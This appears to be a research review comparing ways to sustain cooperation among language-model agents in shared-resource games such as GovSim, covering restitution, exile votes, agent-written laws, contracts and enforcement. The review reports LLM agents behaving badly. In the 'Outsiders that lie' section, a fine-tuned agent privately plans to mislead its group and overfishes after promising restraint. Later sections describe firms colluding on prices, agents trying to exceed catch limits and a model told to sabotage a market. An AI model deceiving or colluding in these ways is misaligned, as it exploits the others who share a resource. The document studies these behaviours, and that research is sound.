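In a calculation on the GovSim lake, the four honest agents each take 10 tons every month, whatever the stock, and the outsider takes 30. The lake is empty in the second month, about as soon as in the experiment with an outsider.

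| Response to the outsider | Stock at start of month 2 | Stock at start of month 3 | Stock at start of month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ejection after month 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Return every month, after regrowth | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Return every month, before regrowth | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ejection fails here because the remaining agents don't adjust. A lake of 60 tons allows a total catch of 30, but they go on taking 10 tons each, or 40 in total. If they took 5 tons each for one month, the stock would rise to 80 and they could go back to 10 tons each indefinitely. Ejection therefore leaves the work of recovery to everyone except the offender. Many groups would probably fail to cut their catch, since the models that Piatti and colleagues tested rarely picked a sustainable harvest on their own. Returning the catch immediately lets the agents keep taking 10 tons each, as they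 did when the lake was full.

I think this is the more likely reason for the gap between ejection and restitution, though it depends on how the experimenters implemented ejection. If the outsider had already emptied the lake by the time the group ejected it, no adjustment could have helped. An experimenter could test this by ejecting the outsider after its first large catch and telling the remaining agents the new limit. If the gap then mostly disappears, the remaining agents' failure to adjust was the main cause.

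The part of the explanation about responsiveness needs its own test. One option is to let the group ask the outsider to put the fish back voluntarily before regrowth, which would repair the lake as well as a vote would, but only if the outsider is willing. It would also help to know which models played the outsider in the Claude runs. If Claude played every role, conversation may have worked because a Claude outsider is easy to persuade rather than because its neighbours were persuasive. Pairing Claude neighbours with an outsider run by another model, and the reverse, would help distinguish between these explanations.

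### Outsiders that lie or ignore penalties

There is independent evidence that one bad agent can defeat a group that relies on conversation. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents about why people use AI assistants. One set described users as mostly exploiting others and another described them as mostly helping others, but both sets covered the same tasks and settings.

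The researchers then placed a single fine-tuned agent among four agents that otherwise managed a common resource sustainably. None of the 15 groups reached the twelfth month when that agent had been trained on the exploitative documents, compared with 14 of 15 when it had been trained on the helpful ones. In every run with the agent trained on the exploitative documents, it privately planned in its first month to mislead the others.

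This outsider is more worrying than one with "be greedy" in its prompt, because its behaviour came from reading about other people's motives. It also shows a weakness of social pressure, since an agent that promises restraint and then overfishes can use the conversation to gain another month. A vote based on recorded catches makes this much harder. Kumar and colleagues didn't test restitution, so we can only guess whether it would have saved these groups.

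Penalties may not change such an agent either. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for karma, Reddit's points, and could gain or lose it by making harmful choices. Agents that were caught and penalised did not choose more safely in the next round. Nine of the ten would have earned more by replacing their harmful choices with their own average safe ones, so small penalties alone don't explain the failure. The game has no shared stock, but the finding supports repairing damage directly where possible instead of waiting for offenders to learn.

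If the group has to return the same agent's catch three months in a row, the agent may be hostile or just broken. *Deliberative Curation* proposes a temporary quarantine for agents that malfunction, followed by ordinary sanctions if the operator doesn't repair the agent in time. On a lake, the group could keep returning the catch while the operator investigates, so the fish wouldn't be at risk while the cause is uncertain.

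### Wrongful votes and abusive majorities

Agents that can vote to confiscate an outsider's catch can do the same to an innocent agent. The abstract of *Restitution Over Deterrence* contains no figures on votes against innocent agents and no test with a dishonest majority, so its finding that cooperation became robust to adversarial outsiders doesn't show that the vote itself is robust.

Agents have a considerable incentive to abuse the power to return catches by vote. Suppose three of the five agents form a bloc and take about 16.7 tons each, 50 tons in total, while the other two take 10 tons each. The bloc then votes to return the other two agents' 20 tons, which leaves 50 tons in the lake, and the stock regrows to 100. The bloc can repeat this every month. Each of its members earns two thirds more than an honest share, and the other two agents earn nothing.

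This problem would show up only in the equality score, which is 0.60. Two common measures, survival time and efficiency, would be perfect, at the full twelve months and 100%. An experiment on voted restitution should therefore report equality and the number of honest agents that lost their catch. It should also include runs in which the outsiders hold the majority.

Bad judgement can have the same effect as bad intent. The models that Kumar and colleagues trained on exploitative users attributed negative intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for their other models. Voters this suspicious might convict another agent on very little evidence. The risk is greater if the group can vote without alleging any breach, as in one of the exile ballots that Rehm put to agents.

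A simple safeguard is to return only the part of the catch that exceeds a published limit. A wrongful vote against an agent that took 10 tons would then return nothing, while the bloc could lose 6.7 tons per member. However, this doesn't deter deliberate overfishing. A designer could add a fine, but should require stronger proof for the fine than for the return, because only the fine can hurt an honest agent.

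Voting adds little, though, once a meter and a published limit determine how much goes back, because the program could return the excess automatically or refuse to release it in the first place. Voting is most useful when the limit is uncertain or the rule calls for judgement, but wrongful votes are also hardest to detect in those cases.

### What people learned from misusing penalties

Human groups have faced the related problem of how to use sanctions without abusing them. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues studied 288 undergraduates in 72 groups of four. The students collected tokens worth two cents each from a shared grid. Uncollected tokens spread into neighbouring empty squares, faster where they were dense, but if a group collected every token, none grew back for the rest of that round. A good strategy yielded about 548 tokens a round, while quickly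 exhausting the grid yielded about 232.

Each group played nine four-minute rounds in three phases. In the phases with penalties, a student could give up one token to take two away from another player. Some groups could chat and penalise from the beginning, some started with neither, and some started with penalties but no chat. The researchers intended this last starting condition to produce badly coordinated and unjustified punishment.

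Half of the groups also received guidance when they began to talk. They were advised to discuss whether, how and why to use penalties, to let both the punisher and the punished explain themselves, and to listen and try to resolve disputes. The researchers based this guidance on restorative justice, which emphasises hearings and reconciliation. They connect that approach with Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions. The table shows the median number of tokens per round, after subtracting penalties, while groups could talk.

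| Experience before talking | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 346.3 | 374.3 |
| Three rounds with neither chat nor penalties | 361.7 | 395.2 |
| Three rounds with penalties but no chat | 351.7 | 420.5 |

Guidance helped in all three cases, and by far the most in groups with a bad experience of penalties. These groups kept their advantage in the final phase, when they could no longer talk or punish. Guided groups were also more likely to agree on how to use penalties (19 of 37 groups, compared with 5 of 35). Among groups that had misused penalties, 7 of 12 with guidance reached such an agreement, compared with 1 of 13 without it.

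Each treatment had 11 to 14 groups, so the exact differences are uncertain. The guidance also asked students to discuss enforcement and told them how to do so fairly, so a plain instruction to talk about penalties might have produced part of the gain.

This experiment is not evidence for returning a catch either, because nobody put tokens back on the grid. DeCaro and colleagues use "restitution" to mean making amends for the harm that penalties cause, and they measured it by asking students whether the punished player had a chance to explain. The experiment is relevant to the accusation and the vote, and suggests adding a hearing between them. An agent that overfished by mistake could say so, and voters could correct an unfounded accusation before acting on it.

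We don't know whether this would carry over to language models. The students improved after experiencing the failure themselves, but an agent without memory starts each session without that experience. A hearing also gives a deceptive agent another chance to mislead the voters, so they should have the recorded catches in front of them, and the hearing has to end before the fish breed.

According to the researchers, successful human institutions warn offenders first and penalise them only if they persist. A warning alone is dangerous when one agent can empty a lake in a month. Returning the excess catch without further penalty can serve the same purpose as a first warning, because it protects the stock and an agent that made an honest mistake loses only the fish it should not have taken.

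### Resources that cannot be returned

In the simulated lake, a caught fish can be put back and breed, but most real fish are dead by the time anyone counts the catch. What a designer can return therefore depends on how far the agent has got in using the resource.

| Resource | Still returnable | Gone for good |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | Live fish in a holding pen | Dead or eaten fish |
| Groundwater | Clean water still in a tank | Water that crops have used |
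| Electricity | Energy in a household's battery, minus losses | Energy that has run an appliance |
| API credit | Credit reserved for a task but unspent | Credit spent on completed calls |
| Computing time | Reserved future hours | Hours already used |

Returning what was taken is hard in the energy store studied by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, because households use the electricity as soon as they draw it at night and have nothing left to give back by the time anybody could vote. A household could repay the store later from its daytime surplus, but that surplus is already too small to cover its own needs at night, so it would have to switch something off. Until it repays, the missing energy slows the store's replenishment if the store is less than half full.

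Money can compensate the other users, but it restores the resource only if somebody can buy more with it. A payment can top up a pool of API credit the same day, but it does little for an aquifer that takes decades to recover. If neither the resource nor a substitute can be restored in time, the institution has to intervene before agents consume the resource. For instance, an agent could submit its request, wait for a short check, and receive the resource only if nobody objects. This delays honest agents too, so the designer might check only unusually large requests and grant small ones immediately. An agent could then avoid the check by splitting a large request into many small ones, so the check should apply to each agent's running total.

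## Letting the agents write and vote on the rules

When agents vote on whether to return a catch, they choose between options the designer has already set. A designer can also let them write the rules. Agents may notice changes during a game that the designer didn't expect, but they may also write bad rules or vote down good ones.

### Imposed rules and chosen rules

According to Rockenbach and Wolff (2017), experimenters first imposed rules on human players and later let them choose, mostly between two ready-made options. Dannenberg and Gallier (2019) surveyed the experiments on choice in *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*. They found that people tend to cooperate more under institutions they have chosen, but that a significant share of players never adopt one, and those players often do badly. They therefore don't conclude that letting people choose is better.

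Letting a group choose its own rules may have little effect by itself. *Endogenous vs. exogenous regulations in the commons* (Abatayo and Lynham, 2016) compared groups that chose their rules with groups that had the same rules imposed on them. Both kinds of group took the same amount from the shared resource, unless the groups that chose could also talk.

*Internal vs. External* made a similar comparison with six agents running GPT-OSS-120B, in ten runs per condition. Some groups had no rules, some proposed and voted on rules every ten rounds, and some received rules that a search program had developed in advance by testing many versions. Each group received a score that combines wealth, survival and harm. In a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, the groups scored 0.336 without rules, 0.376 with their own rules and 0.472 with the imposed ones.

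The imposed rules required every agent to contribute all 10 of its tokens, spend a token punishing anyone who gave less, and announce that it would contribute. The score would be 0.475 if every agent always contributed everything, so nearly all of them must have obeyed. That left almost nobody to punish, so the plain instruction to contribute may explain most of the gain. The agents' own rules usually set a minimum contribution, but no program applied the penalties for falling short.

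The ranking reversed when the experimenters lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so every 10 tokens in the pot returned only 7.5 to the group. The imposed rules still required full contributions and scored 0.477, compared with 0.513 for no rules and 0.536 for rules the agents wrote after seeing the new multiplier. An imposed rule can do very well while the designer's assumptions hold. *Internal vs. External* suggests starting with such a rule and letting the agents amend it, but does not test this combination.

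### How a law passes in GovSim-SelfGovern

In GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's version of the GovSim fishery, the agents' laws have force because they are Python programs that the simulation runs. By contrast, the elected stewards in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* could only recommend a quota, and the norms in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* were sentences that each agent interpreted for itself.

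1. Five agents fish and then discuss possible rules.
2. Agents propose laws. A law can change catch limits, the penalty for exceeding them, the agents' savings, a common treasury, or who remains in the game.
3. A checker runs each law on a copy of the game. If the law breaks a restriction, its author sees the error and gets up to two attempts to repair it.
4. The agents vote on the laws that pass the check. They see a one-sentence summary of each law and a list of what it would change immediately, including the name of anyone it would remove.
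5. A law with majority support takes effect and runs again every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

The checker rejects laws that create money, overdraw the treasury or remove every agent. It also rejects a catch limit that would leave an agent with too little to survive. It doesn't test whether a law is fair or a catch limit is sustainable.

Every agent needs 7 tons of fish a round. If it catches less, it uses its savings, and if they run out, it starves and leaves the game for good. Rehm's main measure is the share of runs that reach the twelfth round without starvation. An exiled agent doesn't count as starved, so a group that exiles four members and keeps one can count as a success.

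### Three lakes

Rehm tested two models from each of four developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash, and Mistral Large 3 and Small 4. Each group consisted of five copies of one model, which together needed 35 tons a round. Each percentage below covers 40 runs, five per model.

| Lake | Capacity in tons | Sustainable catch at the lowest capacity | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws |
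|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 100 throughout | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The capacity of the two shrinking lakes falls by at most 15 tons a round. A group that catches half the capacity each round gets 50 tons in the first round and 42.5 in the second, which is 22.5 tons more than it needs for those two rounds. On the tight lake, its catch is 2.5 tons short in each of the last nine rounds, or 22.5 tons in total, so everyone can survive only if the group saves the whole surplus. On the fatal lake, the later shortfall is 7 tons a round, and the same savings last only about three rounds.

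Catch limits can't solve this problem. The checker requires each agent's limit plus savings to be at least 7 tons, so the limits of five agents without savings add up to at least 35 tons. The fatal lake can replace only 28 tons, exactly enough for four agents.

Laws seem to have helped on the ample lake, where the success rate rose from 52.5% to 75.0%. The p-value for this increase is .035, but it rises to .211 after correction for the six comparisons made. Much of the increase came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from no successful runs to four out of five. Without Haiku, the rate rose from 60% to 74%. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, falling from three successes to one. On the two shrinking lakes, laws did not significantly change survival.

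### Three changes to the fatal lake

Rehm then changed one condition at a time on the fatal lake. In one version the agents used extended reasoning. In another the treasury started with 100 units, each worth a ton of fish. In a third, one agent could enact laws alone.

| Version | No starvation | Exile laws passed | Agents left in runs that reached round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | 2.5% | 5 of 147 | 1.8 |
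| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 47 of 156 | 2.2 |
| Stocked treasury | 27.5% | 5 of 49 | 4.3 |
| Single lawmaker | 15.0% | 32 of 32 | 1.7 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages and includes runs in which some agents starved.

Extended reasoning and the treasury led to the same survival rate but very different communities. All eleven successful groups with extended reasoning had exiled members. They proposed hardly more exile laws than the ordinary groups, but passed 30% of them, compared with 3%. They also approved a larger share of laws in general (62%, compared with 24%). The lake could feed four agents, so groups that ended with about two had probably exiled more than they needed to, or had started exiling members after overfishing left them with no better option.

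With a stocked treasury, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. A shortfall of 7 tons per round over nine rounds totals 63 tons, so the treasury's 100 units were more than enough to cover it. The agents still had to pass a law to pay the money out, and five of the eight models never succeeded. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 succeeded in three each.

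One group running Mistral Small 4 enacted a law to top up poor agents' savings but omitted the step that takes the money from the treasury. The law passed the check because no agent was then poor enough to trigger a payment. Whenever an agent later became poor enough, the checker cancelled the payment because it would have created money. A designer who can afford a reserve should probably write the payout rule too.

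The single lawmaker needed no vote, so every exile law it proposed took effect, but the rise to 15.0% could be due to chance (p = .062 before any correction). All six successes came from Qwen 3.5 122B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and lawmakers running three of the other models never proposed an exile. Single lawmakers also enacted only 3.27 laws per run, fewer than five agents did under majority vote (3.73) or with extended reasoning (10.62). Rehm notes that the result therefore mixes the effects of concentrated power and less legislation. Testing a single lawmaker with extended reasoning would help separate them.

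The checker also prevented laws from removing the lawmaker, who could therefore exile everyone else without any risk to itself.

### Voting down removals

Without extended reasoning or the other changes, agents proposed 2,171 valid laws across the three lakes and passed 531.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal of a member named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
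| Removal only if a later condition is met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm concludes that the vote is the bottleneck, because agents write laws that could save the group and then vote them down. Human groups have a similar problem. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* reports that almost all the institutions it surveys improve cooperation when players implement them, but that players don't always implement them.

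On the ample lake, the same reluctance protected the agents. Nobody had to leave, yet agents proposed 117 laws that could remove members, and voters passed only three. Many of the proposals on the fatal lake were drastic. Of the 118 that would have removed named members immediately, 91 would have removed at least two at once, and only one of those 91 passed. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of the four removed agents voted for it. That group was the only one of the 40 to reach the twelfth round without starvation.

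Self-interest explains part of the opposition. Nearly all the removal laws (98%) selected agents in the code by a criterion, such as time in the game, rather than by name. The agent that wrote a law then learned from the check whom it would remove. Without extended reasoning, agents on the fatal lake voted for a law they had written 66% of the time if it removed only others, but 19% of the time if it removed them. But agents that a law would have spared rarely supported it either. They voted for only 18% of the immediate removals under ordinary majority rule.

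### Changing what voters see

The live votes involved different laws in different situations, so Rehm also ran a controlled test. It used a conservation law, taken from one of the fatal-lake runs, that removes any agent that can't meet its needs once the stock falls to a set level. In one version, the stock was already below that level, and the ballot named the agent that would be removed. In the other, the removal would happen only if the stock fell to 10 tons, so the ballot named nobody. The eight models approved the immediate removal 8.3% of the time and the deferred one 54.7% of the time.

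A 1962 argument by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, which appears in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), may explain this. People who disagree about a particular outcome may still agree on a general rule if they don't know how it will affect them. Voters considering a deferred removal have some of this uncertainty, because they don't know who will be short of fish when it takes effect.

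I don't think presentation explains the whole gap. One version certainly removes an agent now, while the other may never remove anyone, so a voter could reasonably reject the first and accept the second. Rehm ran a follow-up that varied the timing and the naming independently to separate the two effects.

| Removal | Ballot doesn't name the agent | Ballot names the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 15.0% | 9.3% |
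| Deferred | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing had the larger effect, but naming the agent to be removed also lowered support for deferred removals, mainly when voters saw their own names. Naming the agent cut support for a voter's own deferred removal from 53.8% to 15.3%, and for another agent's from 56.1% to 50.6%.

Two thirds of the voters who saw only the summary mentioned the deferred removal when they explained their vote, so most of them had noticed it. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full source code, that share rose to 80% and approval fell from 74.3% to 35.4%. Approval of a harmless version of the law fell by almost as much, from 80.8% to 45.2%, so seeing the code seems to make voters more cautious in general.

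Deferred removals pass more easily, but that is not reason enough to write them. A law that takes effect at a stock of 10 tons would act too late to save the group, because the sustainable catch is then 5 tons, too little for even one agent. Across all the live runs, agents enacted 66 deferred removal laws, and the group later removed someone in only 24 cases. On the fatal lake, all seven groups that first removed a member in the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until after the sixth round. Groups that act early may also be healthier to begin with, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

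A sentence or two of advice can change votes even more. In a separate set of 5,760 ballots, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that removed one named member. On a lake that could feed only four, 34% accepted their own removal. That share rose to 91% when a note praised sacrifice for the community and promised a reward, and fell to 2.5% when a note told agents to put their own survival first. Each percentage comes from 80 ballots. The first note also endorsed removals directly, so Rehm treats 91% as an upper bound on the effect of framing.

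Another note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. It reduced support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while a note that the removed agent would not survive long reduced it by only 10. Rehm interprets this to mean that procedure matters more to the agents than harm to a peer. But the proposed law met none of the three conditions, so an agent following the note had to reject the law.

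### What a designer has to decide

The first decision is which rules the agents may make. Letting them limit catches and make payments from a treasury is safer than letting them exile each other, because a bad limit is easier to reverse than an exile. Exile was hard to avoid on the fatal lake only because each agent needed 7 tons every round. Many real agents can slow down or wait. If the agents on the lake could manage on less, all five could take 5.6 tons each round, or they could take turns sitting out a round while the other four took 7 tons each.

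If exile is necessary, it could require a larger majority than other laws. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* similarly recommends a more demanding procedure for changing basic rules than for changing ordinary ones. However, requiring a larger majority can also block a useful removal. The law that removed four agents passed by three votes to two, and so did a deferred removal in another group that avoided starvation.

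The checker could reject catch limits that add up to more than the sustainable catch, where agents can manage on less. It should also test each law in several invented situations, such as a nearly empty lake, an empty treasury and an agent with no savings. These tests would have caught the faulty payout law before the vote, and would also show when a deferred removal takes effect.

Voters should see the results of those runs as well as the immediate effects. A summary based on the author's description, which can be wrong, isn't enough. The comments in the law that removed four agents described a "fair lottery", but the code ranked agents by their time in the game.

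Whether to show voters names is harder to decide. Names encourage agents to protect themselves, but if the program has already identified the agent a law will remove, hiding the name means that agent votes without knowing what it is consenting to. It is better to hold the vote before anyone knows whom the law will affect, and to show voters the criterion and the stock level that will trigger it. That level has to be high enough for a removal to help.

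These recommendations rest on experiments with groups of five identical agents and only five runs per model in each condition. Each controlled ballot experiment used a single law, and its voters read about the scarcity in a prompt instead of experiencing it. None of the groups included an outsider that tried to misuse the legislature.

GovSim-SelfGovern also doesn't show whether agents gain anything from writing the laws themselves. To test this, an experimenter could impose one group's laws, at the same times they were enacted, on an identical group that can't vote, much as Abatayo and Lynham did with people. If both groups survive equally often, the benefit comes from the laws, and a designer who already has good laws can impose them without a vote.

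## Comparing the levers and choosing among them

A designer who can use only one or two levers needs to know how they compare when the agents and the shared resource are the same, and whether one still helps once another is in place. No published study appears to have varied monitoring, a steward and restitution (or any other sanction) separately within one commons game. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper, calls for roughly this kind of test, with experiments that vary the resource, the mix of agents, the method of enforcement and the way a group repairs damage. Most existing direct comparisons come from games without a shared stock.

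### Contracts and mediators in simple games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents, testing each on four dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns nothing. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price between $2 and $5, and the one with the lower price gains a bonus at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return. The fourth is a public goods game with three players.

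The scores below are averages over all four dilemmas, where 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues tested two versions of reputation.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 |
| Reputation, longer record | A new partner each round, whose record also covers its earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, short record | A new partner each round, with a record of its own recent games | 0.32 |
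| Repetition | The same partners again, with an 80% chance of each further round | 0.59 |
| Mediation | A program with published rules that plays for anyone who delegates to it | 0.70 |
| Contract | Payments between players that depend on what each one does | 0.80 |

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which played both with and without reasoning. *CoopEval* ran every match-up three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. It prompted each agent to maximise its own points. Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time, whether or not it reasoned first.

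In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among selfish players, so theory doesn't explain the gaps between them. Mediation and contracts have a practical advantage because one good proposal can be enough for the whole group. Each agent proposes a mediator or a contract, and the agents then vote and play under the winner.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect if only one does. Delegating then never earns a player less than defecting, and it earns 2 points instead of 1 if the other player also delegates. A contract can go further and make cooperating strictly better whatever the others do. In the three-player public goods game, a player gains half a unit by keeping its unit instead of contributing it. If a contract makes every player that keeps its unit pay 0.3 to each of the other two, the 0.6 it pays outweighs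 that gain. Of the contracts proposed in that game, 94% made contributing the best choice in this way. Repetition and reputation give agents no such guarantee, so each agent has to judge what its partners will do.

Reputation may have done worst because agents used it badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

The advantage of contracts over mediation is less certain. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to the mediator that had won the vote. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who switch to models with higher payoffs, the scores for both mechanisms rose to about 1.00, and the score for repetition reached 0.99.

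### The same ideas in a marketplace

Contracts ranked fifth among the eight conditions in the marketplace where Ng and Shen tested voluntary sanctions. All eight began with the same 18 traders, and the experimenters added 16 programmed cheats in three batches after round 50. The last column gives the average utility of an honest agent over 200 rounds.

| Condition | How it works | Utility |
|---|---|---|
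| Mediation | A program completes a trade if both sides delegate it | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents drop trading partners and ask for new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program detects offenders, then warns, fines and suspends them | 1,288 |
| Communication alone | Agents can only talk | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Two agents agree on delivery, with a penalty of 6 for a breach | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 1,105 |
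| Complaints | A guilty agent pays 5 and its victim receives 3 | 852 |
| Voluntary sanctions | An agent gives up 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

A single contract covers the whole game in *CoopEval*, but these traders needed a new one for every exchange. They created 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Of the 3,330 that came due, agents breached 21%. Ng and Shen blame the poor result on this friction, which cut the number of trades from 12,563 to 2,717. Friction can't fully explain the result, since agents with contracts still earned 93% as much as agents that could only talk.

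The complaints condition comes closest to restitution, because part of the penalty goes to the victim. Ng and Shen think it failed because agents had to pay 1 unit to complain and risked a further fine if the complaint was invalid. Paying one trader for its loss is also different from restoring a stock that everyone uses.

Each condition ran only once, so luck may explain some of the differences between them. When Ng and Shen replaced the programmed cheats with a language model told to sabotage the market, honest agents earned 14% more. They suggest the saboteur may have helped trade by accident, but the run may also have been lucky. If luck caused that gain, it could also explain the 13% drop in utility under the strongest of their six attacks on mediation. The gap between mediation and voluntary sanctions is much larger, but the order of the conditions in the middle of the table could easily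 change in a second run.

Rankings can also change from one game to another, even when the models and mechanisms stay the same. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven models in three financial games. Their bank run is like the lake in that each withdrawal forces the bank to sell assets at a discount, which leaves less for everyone else. They compared three kinds of commitment: the bank pays depositors to stay, it asks them to stay without payment, or the depositors form their own coalition. Coalitions did best in the bank run, raising welfare from 0.22 to 0.74 on a scale from the worst outcome to the best. In a game about renewing loans, unpaid agreements organised by the borrower did better than coalitions (0.63 compared with 0.56), but with 35 runs behind each figure, that gap is small enough to doubt. In all three games, commitments worked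 best when many agents made them early, before others began to protect themselves.

### Written rules and enforced rules

The market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gives the clearest comparison between telling agents a rule and enforcing it. A written ban on collusion gave no reliable improvement, while a program that enforced published penalties cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash controlled each of the two firms, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs.

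The program looked for signs of collusion in public prices, quantities and market shares. It first warned a suspected firm, then fined it, then suspended it, and firms could return to good standing by behaving well. The penalties follow the same break-even logic as a fine on the lake.

Enforcement reduced collusion but did not end it. The average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), leaving it close to the level the study labels moderate.

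Written rules sometimes work. In a task about passing on confidential files, Abdullah X found no violations in 384 episodes with a detailed written rule, which matched the result of the best form of enforcement.

Enforcement can also make things worse if the rule is bad, as happened in the lake game in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026). The game, GovSimContract, extends AgentElect. Some groups could only talk, some voted on a written agreement that nobody enforced, and some voted on an agreement that a coding agent turned into a program. The 900 games used five models, and regrowth was predictable in half the games and random in the other half. The mix of agents with selfish and prosocial goals also varied. This design makes the study the closest published one to the missing test, although a single contract could combine quotas, fines, payments and temporary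 exclusion.

Compared with talk alone, unenforced agreements raised the groups' total gain by about 30 under both kinds of regrowth. Enforced agreements lowered total gain by 28 when regrowth was predictable and made no clear difference when regrowth was random. When regrowth was predictable, selfish groups with an enforced agreement may have kept their fish longer (8.3 months versus 6.2, with wide margins of error), but their efficiency fell from 0.84 to 0.65.

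The agents had set catch limits well below what the lake could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the agreement was clearly wasteful. Agents can ignore a limit that is too low only if the program doesn't enforce it. The enforcement itself worked. Selfish agents tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds, and the program cut their catches to the limit.

### What carries over to a lake

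Mediation in the marketplace and the enforced limits in GovSimContract both stop a breach before it does any damage. That advantage should be greater on a lake, where damage carries over into later months. The market firms can collude for a few rounds before a penalty arrives and still compete normally afterwards, but a lake overfished for that long may have no fish left.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator protects a lone delegator by defecting on that player's behalf, but this threat does not protect a shared lake. Suppose four agents delegate and a fifth refuses. If the mediator responds by overfishing for the four, it helps to empty the lake. If it keeps taking 10 tons for each of them, nothing limits the fifth agent's catch. The mediator can protect the stock only if it also limits agents that haven't delegated, which makes it a built-in cap.

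Contracts have a similar gap. In the earlier example, an agent that takes 20 tons gains 6 tons, while the other four lose 16 in total. A contract could require it to compensate them in full, which would remove the temptation to overfish. But the fish stock would still regrow to only 80 tons, and an agent that plans to overfish has no reason to sign.

None of the four dilemmas in *CoopEval* has a resource stock that changes as the agents play. Tewolde and colleagues leave sequential dilemmas, such as sharing a lake, to future work.

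The POLIS experiment with 100 units of computing capacity at least compares several rules for the same shared resource. When GPT-4.1 Mini agents were told to maximise everyone's welfare, efficiency was 0.83 with no cap, 0.93 with a visible cap and a reminder to ask only for what the task needs, 0.96 with a hidden cap, and 0.97 with a price on congestion. Like this model's earlier results, these figures need a fresh test. The game also lasts only one round, so the resource has no chance to regrow.

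### The levers side by side

The table starts from what each lever changes, because a lever can only help with a failure that the group actually has.

| Lever | What it changes | Failure it addresses | Best evidence | Cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | What agents know | Overuse that nobody can trace | More of the stock left in the sustainability game, with one run per setting | Meters or inspections | Nobody acts on the information |
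| Peer reporting | Who detects a breach | Lying and other breaches that a meter misses | Checked reports removed violators faster than compliant agents | A reliable checker | False accusations |
| Steward | Who informs, plans or decides | Lack of a common plan | Elected groups in AgentElect caught more than leaderless ones | The steward's share, if nothing limits it | A greedy or dishonest steward |
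| Peer punishment | The payoffs of offender and punisher | Profitable overuse | Good results with people, mixed results with language models | Payoff lost on both sides | Too little punishment, or too much |
| Automatic fine | The offender's payoff | Profitable overuse | Less collusion in the market run by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Detection, and mistaken fines | The agent ignores payoffs, and the damage remains |
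| Restitution | The stock | Overuse by an agent that fines don't deter | Results 2.7 to 4.3 times better with a greedy outsider | Fast checks, with catches held until they finish | A late return, or a vote against an honest agent |
| Exclusion | Who may use the resource | Repeated overuse, or too many users | More groups avoided starvation when Rehm's agents reasoned longer and exiled members | The excluded agent's work | It comes too late, or a majority abuses it |
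| Agent-written law | The rules | Changes that the designer didn't foresee | Less starvation on Rehm's ample lake, but not clearly beyond chance | Drafting, checking and voting | Voters reject useful laws |
| Built-in cap | What agents can do | Any use above the limit | Limits held in the game by Huang and colleagues, but catches fell | Control of the access point | A wrong limit binds everyone |

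The baseline runs should show which row to begin with. If agents overfish because they can't work out the limit, the designer should first tell them what it is. If they know the limit and exceed it for profit, a fine may work, as long as a trial shows that they respond to fines. If they don't, restitution or a cap is better. A group that holds back too much needs a higher target, which a steward or a published quota can supply. More enforcement would probably make its problem worse.

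The published percentages are a poor basis for ranking the rows because they measure different things from different starting points. Elections in AgentElect raised survival time by 128.6%, voted restitution improved results by 170% to 330%, and enforcement cut severe collusion by 89%. The starting point also limits the possible gain. In a six-month AgentElect run, a group that would otherwise last one month can improve by at most 500%, while one that would last 3.5 months can improve by at most 71%.

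Even on a common scale, the tests would differ in difficulty and in which features they combine. In AgentElect, for example, the steward also has a private view of the catches.

### A test that varies the levers together

A modified GovSim lake could host the missing test, with three things that the experimenter sets independently.

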